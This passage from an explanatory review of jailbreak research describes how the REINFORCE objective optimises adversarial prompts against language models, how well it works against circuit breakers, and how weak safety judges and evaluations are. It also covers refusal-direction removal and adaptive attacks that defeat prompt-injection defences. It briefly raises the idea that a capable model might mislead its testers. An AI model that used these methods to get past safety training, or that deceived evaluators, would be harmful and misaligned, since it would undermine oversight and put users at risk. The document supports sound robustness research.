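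Nobody can add up all possible responses, and sampling a response involves discrete choices that block an ordinary gradient. REINFORCE, a method that Ronald Williams published in 1992, solves both problems. The gradient of log P equals the gradient of P divided by P, so

∇J(x) = Σ R(y) ∇P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x) R(y) ∇log P(y|x).

The last expression is an average over the model's own responses, so an attacker can estimate it by sampling a few responses, scoring each one, and averaging R(y) ∇log P(y|x). The attacker needs the judge's score but not its gradient. Developers use the same formula in reinforcement learning to change a model's parameters, but here only the prompt changes.

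Because no reward is negative, this estimate pushes the prompt towards every sampled response, including the useless ones, and relies on the better ones to push harder. With only a few samples, that makes the estimate very noisy. Geisler and colleagues therefore subtract from each reward the average reward of the other samples. With three responses that score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, the weights are

- 0.9 − (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.75
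- 0.1 − (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = −0.45
- 0.2 − (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = −0.30

The next step makes the first response more likely and the other two less likely. The subtraction doesn't bias the estimate, because the probabilities of all responses always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0.

If all the responses score zero, however, all the weights are zero and the search has no direction to follow. Geisler and colleagues fix this by adding an imaginary extra sample with a reward of 0.1 to the comparison. If three responses all score 0, each then gets a weight of −0.1/3, or about −0.03, and the search moves away from them. If all three score 1, each gets 1 − 2.1/3 = 0.3, and the search moves towards them.

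The affirmative objective is a special case of this estimate. If the attacker always uses the same compliant sentence as its sample, gives it a reward of 1 and subtracts no baseline, the estimate is ∇log P of that sentence, which is the gradient that GCG and PGD used before.

### Four responses per step

At first, an attack on a well-trained model hardly ever samples a harmful response. If one response in a thousand is harmful, the attacker needs about a thousand samples on average to find one. Geisler and colleagues therefore supplement random sampling with selected responses. At each step they use up to four responses: a seed, normally the affirmative sentence from earlier attacks; one random response; the greedy response, produced by always picking the most likely next token; and the most harmful response found so far. They also give the seed a reward of at least 0.5, regardless of the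 judge's score.

The old target, an affirmative sentence, still guides the search, especially early on. In one attack on Llama 3, this sentence became more likely at first. The random response was harmful at step 7, and the greedy response was too at step 17. After that, the affirmative sentence became less likely again because the attack had found a better target.

Using hand-picked samples also biases the attack's estimate of the expected reward. Geisler and colleagues call their objective asymptotically consistent but acknowledge that the version they run is not strictly consistent. The weights in that version's loss depend on the responses in the current batch, so loss values from different steps aren't fully comparable. They report that the loss still tracks the attack's progress well.

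When they added the samples one at a time on Llama 3, the random response raised the success rate only from 0.35, with the seed alone, to 0.36. Extending the seed to a longer response didn't help either. Adding the best harmful response, kept from earlier successes, raised the rate to 0.56, and adding the greedy response, the model's most likely answer, raised it to 0.73.

### Results on HarmBench

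The main test used 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests with its own judges. Geisler and colleagues left the other settings of GCG and PGD unchanged and replaced only the objective. These are the shares of requests on which each attack succeeded:

| Model | GCG, affirmative | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, affirmative | PGD, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
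| Gemma 1.1 7B | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The new objective did better in all ten comparisons. GCG's success rate on Llama 3 rose from 0.35 to 0.73, a gain of 76 requests, which is far too many to be chance. PGD's success rate on Llama 2 rose from 0.17 to 0.22, but that is only ten more requests in a single run and could easily be noise. Vicuna was already so easy to attack that there was little room for improvement.

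The scores cover only the greedy response to each prompt. Random sampling might produce a harmless answer where the greedy one was harmful, or the reverse, so the table doesn't directly measure the probability that the new objective is meant to maximise.

The attacks in the table ran for the same number of steps with either objective, but with the new one a GCG step took on average 9.4 times as long and a PGD step 33.3 times as long, because the model has to write out responses and the judge has to score them. Geisler and colleagues therefore also compared the attacks by running time on 50 of the requests, and let ordinary GCG run for 5,000 steps instead of 500. On Llama 3, both REINFORCE attacks were still ahead of it for most running times, so the extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gains.

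On an undefended model, choosing a better fixed opening sentence as the target can improve an attack nearly as much as REINFORCE does by giving up the fixed target. AdvPrefix, a method by Sicheng Zhu and colleagues, searches for openings that suit the model under attack. With these openings and the affirmative objective, GCG reached 0.70 on Llama 3, compared with 0.73 for REINFORCE with the standard opening. AdvPrefix and REINFORCE together reached 0.81.

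### From 2% to 50% on circuit breakers

The difference was larger on the defended Llama 3. According to the paper's abstract, the new objective raises the success rate against circuit breakers from 2% to 50%, but the seed and the set of requests also changed between those figures. With the standard affirmative sentence as the seed, the rate rose from 2% to 23%. To reach 50%, Geisler and colleagues seeded each attack with the most harmful response they had already obtained from the undefended Llama 3. They could do this only for requests on which the attack on the undefended model had succeeded, and the 50% is a share of that subset.

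If the subset consists of the 73% of requests on which REINFORCE succeeded against the undefended model, half of it is about 37% of all 200 requests, assuming no successes on the rest. The 2% is a share of all the requests, including those on which the attack failed against the undefended model.

The AdvPrefix results give a cleaner comparison. With the same tailored openings as seeds, the affirmative objective reached 14% and REINFORCE 48%, and the paper doesn't mark either figure as coming from a subset. The headline is roughly right about how far a well-seeded attack can get, but changing the objective alone raises the success rate from 2% to 23%, or from 14% to 48%, depending on the seed. Geisler and colleagues also mention that the defended model often stutters late in its responses, so some of the answers counted as successes may be of little use to an attacker.

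Huang and colleagues (2024) had reached a similar result in *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* by adding an objective that directly counteracts the model's internal tendency to refuse. Their attack, optimised on the ordinary Llama 3, succeeded on 25% of requests against circuit breakers, compared with 2.5% for GCG applied to the defended model itself. Two changes of objective thus achieved about ten times the success rate of ordinary GCG without sending vectors to the model.

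### How much the gradient contributes

GCG uses its objective twice in each step, first to propose token swaps and then to choose among them. Geisler and colleagues separated these two uses on Llama 3. In one version, they proposed swaps at random instead of using the gradient, and used the new objective only to choose among them. This version beat ordinary GCG by a large margin.

Random proposals were worse than gradient-based ones under the same selection rule, so the gradient provides some information. But when the new objective was used for selection, gradients from the old affirmative objective worked about as well as gradients from the new one. Geisler and colleagues suspect this is because GCG tries 512 candidates per step, enough to include some good ones either way. PGD has no such pool of candidates, so the result may not apply to it.

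The experiment suggests that the choice of objective matters more than the gradient, at least for GCG on this one model. It also suggests that simpler attacks based on random search could benefit from the new objective, as Geisler and colleagues point out. These attacks would still need access to the model's probabilities, because the selection rule compares how likely the sampled responses are under each candidate prompt.

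### Attacking the model or the judge

In the GCG experiments, the HarmBench judge, a model based on Llama 2 13B, supplied both the reward during the attack and the final score. An attack that optimises a judge's score may find harmless responses that the judge misclassifies as harmful, and these would then count as successes. The affirmative attacks do not use the judge during optimisation, so the comparison might unfairly favour REINFORCE.

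Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's shortcomings affect their objective, but they saw no systematic problem in a random selection of successful responses and expect the attack to improve as judges do. The final score also covers up to 512 tokens, while the attack uses only the first 128. This is a weak safeguard, because a judge fooled by the beginning of a response may well be fooled by the whole.

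The PGD experiments are a better test because they used a different judge, based on Mistral 7B, for the reward. On Gemma 1.1 2B, 96% of the REINFORCE attacks succeeded after 128 tokens according to the Mistral judge, but only 70% according to the Llama judge. With the affirmative objective, which doesn't optimise for either judge, the gap was much smaller, at 66% against 58%. Optimising against the Mistral judge apparently produced some responses that only that judge classified as harmful.

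Even so, most of the improvement remains when the other judge scores the responses. PGD's success rate on full-length responses, as scored by the Llama judge, rose from 56% to 82% on Gemma 1.1 2B, by 30 points on the larger Gemma and by 12 points on Llama 3. However, both judges come from HarmBench and may make some of the same errors.

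## What attacks can show about a model's safety, 2025–2026

A successful attack proves that a model can fail, but a failed attack may mean either that the model is robust or that the attack was too weak. Geisler and his co-authors had encountered this problem with graph defences in 2022 and with circuit breakers in 2024. In 2025 and 2026, he and his colleagues in Munich examined how researchers across the field test language models.

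Several of those colleagues, though not Geisler, state the problem as a bound. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, define the worst-case change in a model's output as

δ*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x̃)),

where x̃ ranges over all the inputs the attacker may use and d measures how far the output moves. Any x̃ that an attacker finds gives a change no larger than δ*. An attack therefore gives a lower bound on the worst-case damage, which is an upper bound on robustness. If an attack breaks 30 of 100 requests, at least 30 are breakable, and the other 70 remain an open question.

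Guaranteeing a limit on the damage an attacker can do would require certification, a mathematical proof that no permitted input can exceed that limit. Most certification methods didn't scale to large datasets even for image classifiers, and language models are far bigger. Attacks are therefore the main evidence about a model's safety, but Schwinn and colleagues consider the automated ones weak. White-box attacks often fail even against undefended language models, though they nearly always succeed against undefended image classifiers.

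Measurement error adds to the uncertainty, as Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), including Geisler, argue in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, a position paper that appeared in 2025 and then at ICML 2026. They divide an evaluation into three stages: choosing the requests, running the attack and scoring the responses.

### Too few requests

The usual collections contain 100 to 500 harmful requests, and researchers often test on only some of them. Geisler's 2024 paper on PGD used 100. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 0.417 to 0.583, so an attack with a true rate of 45% or 55% could produce this result. Halving the interval's width would take about 600 requests, because the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

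Beyer and colleagues reexamined a 2024 claim by Guan and colleagues that OpenAI's o1 refused more harmful requests than its competitors and fewer harmless ones. On 250 harmless prompts that sound suspicious, o1 responded properly to 232 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 222. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 12% of the time. On 313 harmful requests, o1 had a clear lead when an automated judge scored the responses (p ≈ 0.004), but with human scoring the lead shrank to 92% against 90%, a difference easily explained by chance (p ≈ 0.38). The original claim still stands because Guan and colleagues also had larger internal datasets. The recalculation is rough because Beyer and colleagues read the counts off a chart and treated the two models' results as independent, although both models answered the same prompts.

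### One attack, several success rates

The second stage is the attack itself. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B several times, changing only details that papers often omit. These included the chat template (the fixed text that marks where a user's message begins and ends), the filter for unusable tokens, and the numerical precision of the model's parameters. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Removing the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, lowered it to 47%.

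The test used only 100 requests, so it has the weakness that the same paper criticises. The interval around 71% runs from about 61% to 80%, and the one around 85% from about 76% to 91%. Chance may explain part of that spread. It is much less likely to explain another result, on Llama 2, where GCG reached 91% after 250 steps but only 63% when the software left out one whitespace token at the start of the target sentence.

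The target sentence can also distort comparisons between models. Beyer and colleagues sent various models a harmless request for a blog post and measured how likely each was to begin with "Sure, here's a blog post". Several safety-trained models, including one with circuit breakers, gave this opening an extremely low probability. Beyer and colleagues suspect that these models had seen similar openings in their safety training. An attack that tries to force such an opening will struggle against these models, which then look more robust than they are. The test used only one prompt, but the result fits the earlier finding that circuit breakers resisted GCG far better with the affirmative objective than with the REINFORCE objective.

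R2D2, a model trained to withstand GCG, shows the same pattern. It was also fairly resistant to other attacks that try to force the standard opening, but not to PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt. Beyer and colleagues therefore want attacks to optimise more directly for success, though they doubt that a fully consistent loss is feasible for models that generate text.

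### Scoring the responses

Most evaluations, like the REINFORCE experiments, score only the greedy response, so they can miss harmful text that a deployed chatbot would sometimes produce.

The judge is a further source of error. Beyer and colleagues ran ten attacks on 25 models and had two common judges, from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, score all 5,269,564 responses. The attack success rates based on the two judges' scores differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. StrongREJECT's stricter definition of success would explain a constant gap, but the gap varies so much that it can change which attack or model ranks first. The comparison can't show which judge is right, because nobody labelled the responses by hand.

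Beyer and colleagues recommend that researchers

- build larger benchmarks, use a small fixed subset for quick experiments and the full set for headline claims, and report uncertainty
- document details such as templates, tokenisation and numerical precision
- compare attacks at the same budget or the same success rate
- test whether a defence also makes the model refuse harmless requests
- sample several responses, use more than one judge, and check about 100 verdicts by hand for each new attack or defence.

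They also want reviewers and conference organisers to enforce such rules, since authors have little reason to spend time on them otherwise.

The paper includes several opposing views. One is that attacks can need hundreds of thousands of model calls per request, so requiring datasets of thousands of requests would shut out many university groups. Small samples are also enough to detect large effects, such as REINFORCE's gain over ordinary GCG on Llama 3. Another objection is that machine learning often advances despite poor metrics, as image generation did.

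A more radical view is that researchers should look inside models instead of scoring what they write, because a capable model might adapt its answers to mislead its testers. Geisler had coauthored one such study, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025). Earlier work had suggested that a single direction among a model's internal vectors controls refusal, so that removing it makes the model comply. Removing the direction (1, 0) from the vector (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent to search for such directions and found cones of them, with up to five dimensions, in models from three families. A cone contains every mixture of a few basic directions with no negative weights. They also found sets of directions in which removing one barely changes how strongly the model expresses the others. On one small model,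 removing several of these together worked better at making it comply than removing one. Refusal therefore seems to depend on several mechanisms, and a monitor that tracks only one direction could miss changes in the others. There may be more mechanisms that the researchers didn't find, so looking inside a model leaves much the same uncertainty as a failed attack.

### An audit of the judges

Another opposing view in the position paper is that judges, though flawed, keep improving and are the only practical option. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit by Leo Schwinn and other researchers in Munich and Montreal, tested how good these judges are. The auditors used 100 HarmBench requests and five attack methods to collect responses from four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The attacks included GCG and its REINFORCE version, but not PGD. People then labelled 6,642 responses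 on a five-point scale. They counted a response as harmful if the model at least partly complied, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't work.

On a balanced sample of these responses, four widely used judges agreed with the human labels only about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. But people labelled only responses that the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded plain refusals, which make up most of a typical attack's output and are much easier to classify. The 55% figure therefore applies to the hard cases, and judges are probably right much more often overall.

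The hard cases still matter because every success counted in an attack success rate is a flagged response. By the audit's counts, people found 1,437 of the 6,642 responses harmful, or 22%. The paper reverses the percentages, giving 78% as harmful, but its observation that the number of responses falls as the harmfulness rating rises fits the counts. If each flagged response had an independent 22% chance of being harmful, one flag would be weak evidence of a successful attack, but ten flagged responses would include at least one harmful response 92% of the time. The auditors therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses per request. Judges' errors probably cluster on particular requests, though, so ten flags may be weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

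The auditors also corrected success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful. For example, a reported success rate of 80% becomes 40% if the judge's precision is 50%. In one comparison, this correction moved the Best-of-N attack from first place to last. Best-of-N makes small random changes to a prompt and tries up to 10,000 versions, which gives the judge thousands of chances to wrongly flag a harmless response.

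One result from the audit supports the worry that REINFORCE learns to exploit judges' errors. A judge called JailJudge scored responses by Llama 3.1 8B. Given a random pair of one harmful and one harmless response, it scored the harmful one higher 64% of the time for ordinary GCG but only 48% for the REINFORCE version, slightly worse than guessing. For several attacks, the auditors also found that flagged responses became no more harmful as the optimisation went on. The optimisation may still have helped, since an attack can produce more flagged responses while the share of them that are harmful stays the same.

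The audit doesn't recalculate the success rates that Geisler and colleagues reported, but it shows that a judge's verdict isn't enough to establish how much of REINFORCE's improvement is real. The figures for circuit breakers need particular care, because Beyer and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges wrongly flagged more responses from models with this defence than from ordinary ones. They also expect these models' garbled output to cause further errors.

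Adding more judges didn't solve the problem. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. This weakens the position paper's advice to use several judges but strengthens its case for checking by hand. The auditors also selected the 41 requests on which judges did best, which raised average accuracy to 70%. That figure may be too high because they chose the requests using the same human labels.

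Geisler and colleagues used a judge partly because they expected people to fall behind advancing models. Their 2025 paper describes writing target responses by hand as an arms race against those models. An attacker who has to specify a failure in advance can find only failures that somebody has thought of. The REINFORCE objective removes the need to write the target but not the need to recognise a failure, which may also become harder. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that non-experts already struggle to tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

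### Stronger tests by other researchers

The best outside evidence for adaptive testing comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a team that included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads while working for someone else.

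Nasr and colleagues mostly used two automated methods. In one, they trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write better attacks. In the other, a language model kept revising the most promising attempts. The MetaSecAlign defence had let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but let through 96% of the revised ones. The reinforcement-learning attack, which used only text, succeeded on every HarmBench request against circuit breakers.

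Most of these attacks were better tailored to the defence and also used far more resources than the originals, so it is hard to say which change mattered more. MELON, another defence, allows a cleaner comparison. It runs the model a second time with a harmless dummy task and raises an alarm if the model tries to take the same action again. The search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without information about how it worked and 95% of the time with full information, so most of the attack's success did not depend on knowledge of the defence.

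The findings are less likely than most to be affected by judge errors, because Nasr and colleagues checked all the attacks by hand. They set no meaningful limit on computing power, since they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. A defence that makes attacks require a hundred times more computing power would therefore look as bad as one that does nothing. Beyer and colleagues have a more practical aim. They say they are not concerned with true worst-case robustness, and they call a model more robust if it is harder to break with realistic methods.

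The same outside researchers are sceptical of the gradient methods on which Geisler built his work. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. Rando and colleagues argue that gradients are less useful for text because it is discrete, that searches over tokens come close to random search, and that people still find better attacks than algorithms do. In a competition held by Nasr and colleagues, more than 500 participants together broke every scenario in a selected subset, while an automated search broke 69% of them. The comparison gave the humans an advantage, since hundreds of them were competing with one algorithm.

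Neither paper offers much new evidence against gradient attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested only one, GCG, and not PGD. They ran GCG against only one defence, where it succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. Rando and colleagues' position paper relies on other people's experiments. Still, the success of random token swaps in Geisler's REINFORCE experiments partly supports their view. Schwinn and colleagues, who work alongside Geisler, also say that standard gradient methods are less effective on text.

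If the sceptics are right, withstanding gradient attacks alone is weak evidence that a model is safe. The case for adaptive testing doesn't depend on gradients, and an evaluator could use PGD or GCG alongside attacks generated by language models and people.

### The case for publishing attacks

Publishing a stronger attack also makes it available to people who want to misuse it. Wollschläger and colleagues, including Geisler, conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks. They argue that their methods need white-box access to open models and are therefore more useful for improving defences than for breaking deployed systems. Nasr and colleagues argue that withholding their attacks would be more dangerous than publishing them, because developers would keep deploying defences that only appear to work.

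The argument from white-box access is weaker than it looks. Anyone can download an open model, and many companies build products on such models, so a model can be both open and deployed. But a published prompt attack adds little to what someone who has downloaded a model could already do by retraining it. It is more useful to someone who wants to misuse a product that runs on an open model but accepts only text, because they could develop the attack on a downloaded copy.

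Attacks can also transfer to closed models, as GCG's suffixes did to GPT-3.5. Transfer is unreliable, but an attacker who can try many prompts needs only one that works. Some of the newer attacks by Nasr and colleagues need only the text that a model returns, not white-box access.

The other half of the argument is that defenders gain more from publication than attackers do, which depends on whether defenders use the published research. Nasr and colleagues found that many developers of defences still tested against fixed lists of old prompts, or ran GCG without adapting it, years after similar failures with image classifiers. But outsiders could discover that circuit breakers were weaker than reported only because the developers had released their models and other researchers had published attacks to build on. Rando and colleagues warn that secrecy prevents this kind of checking and may make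 models appear safer while reducing understanding of them.
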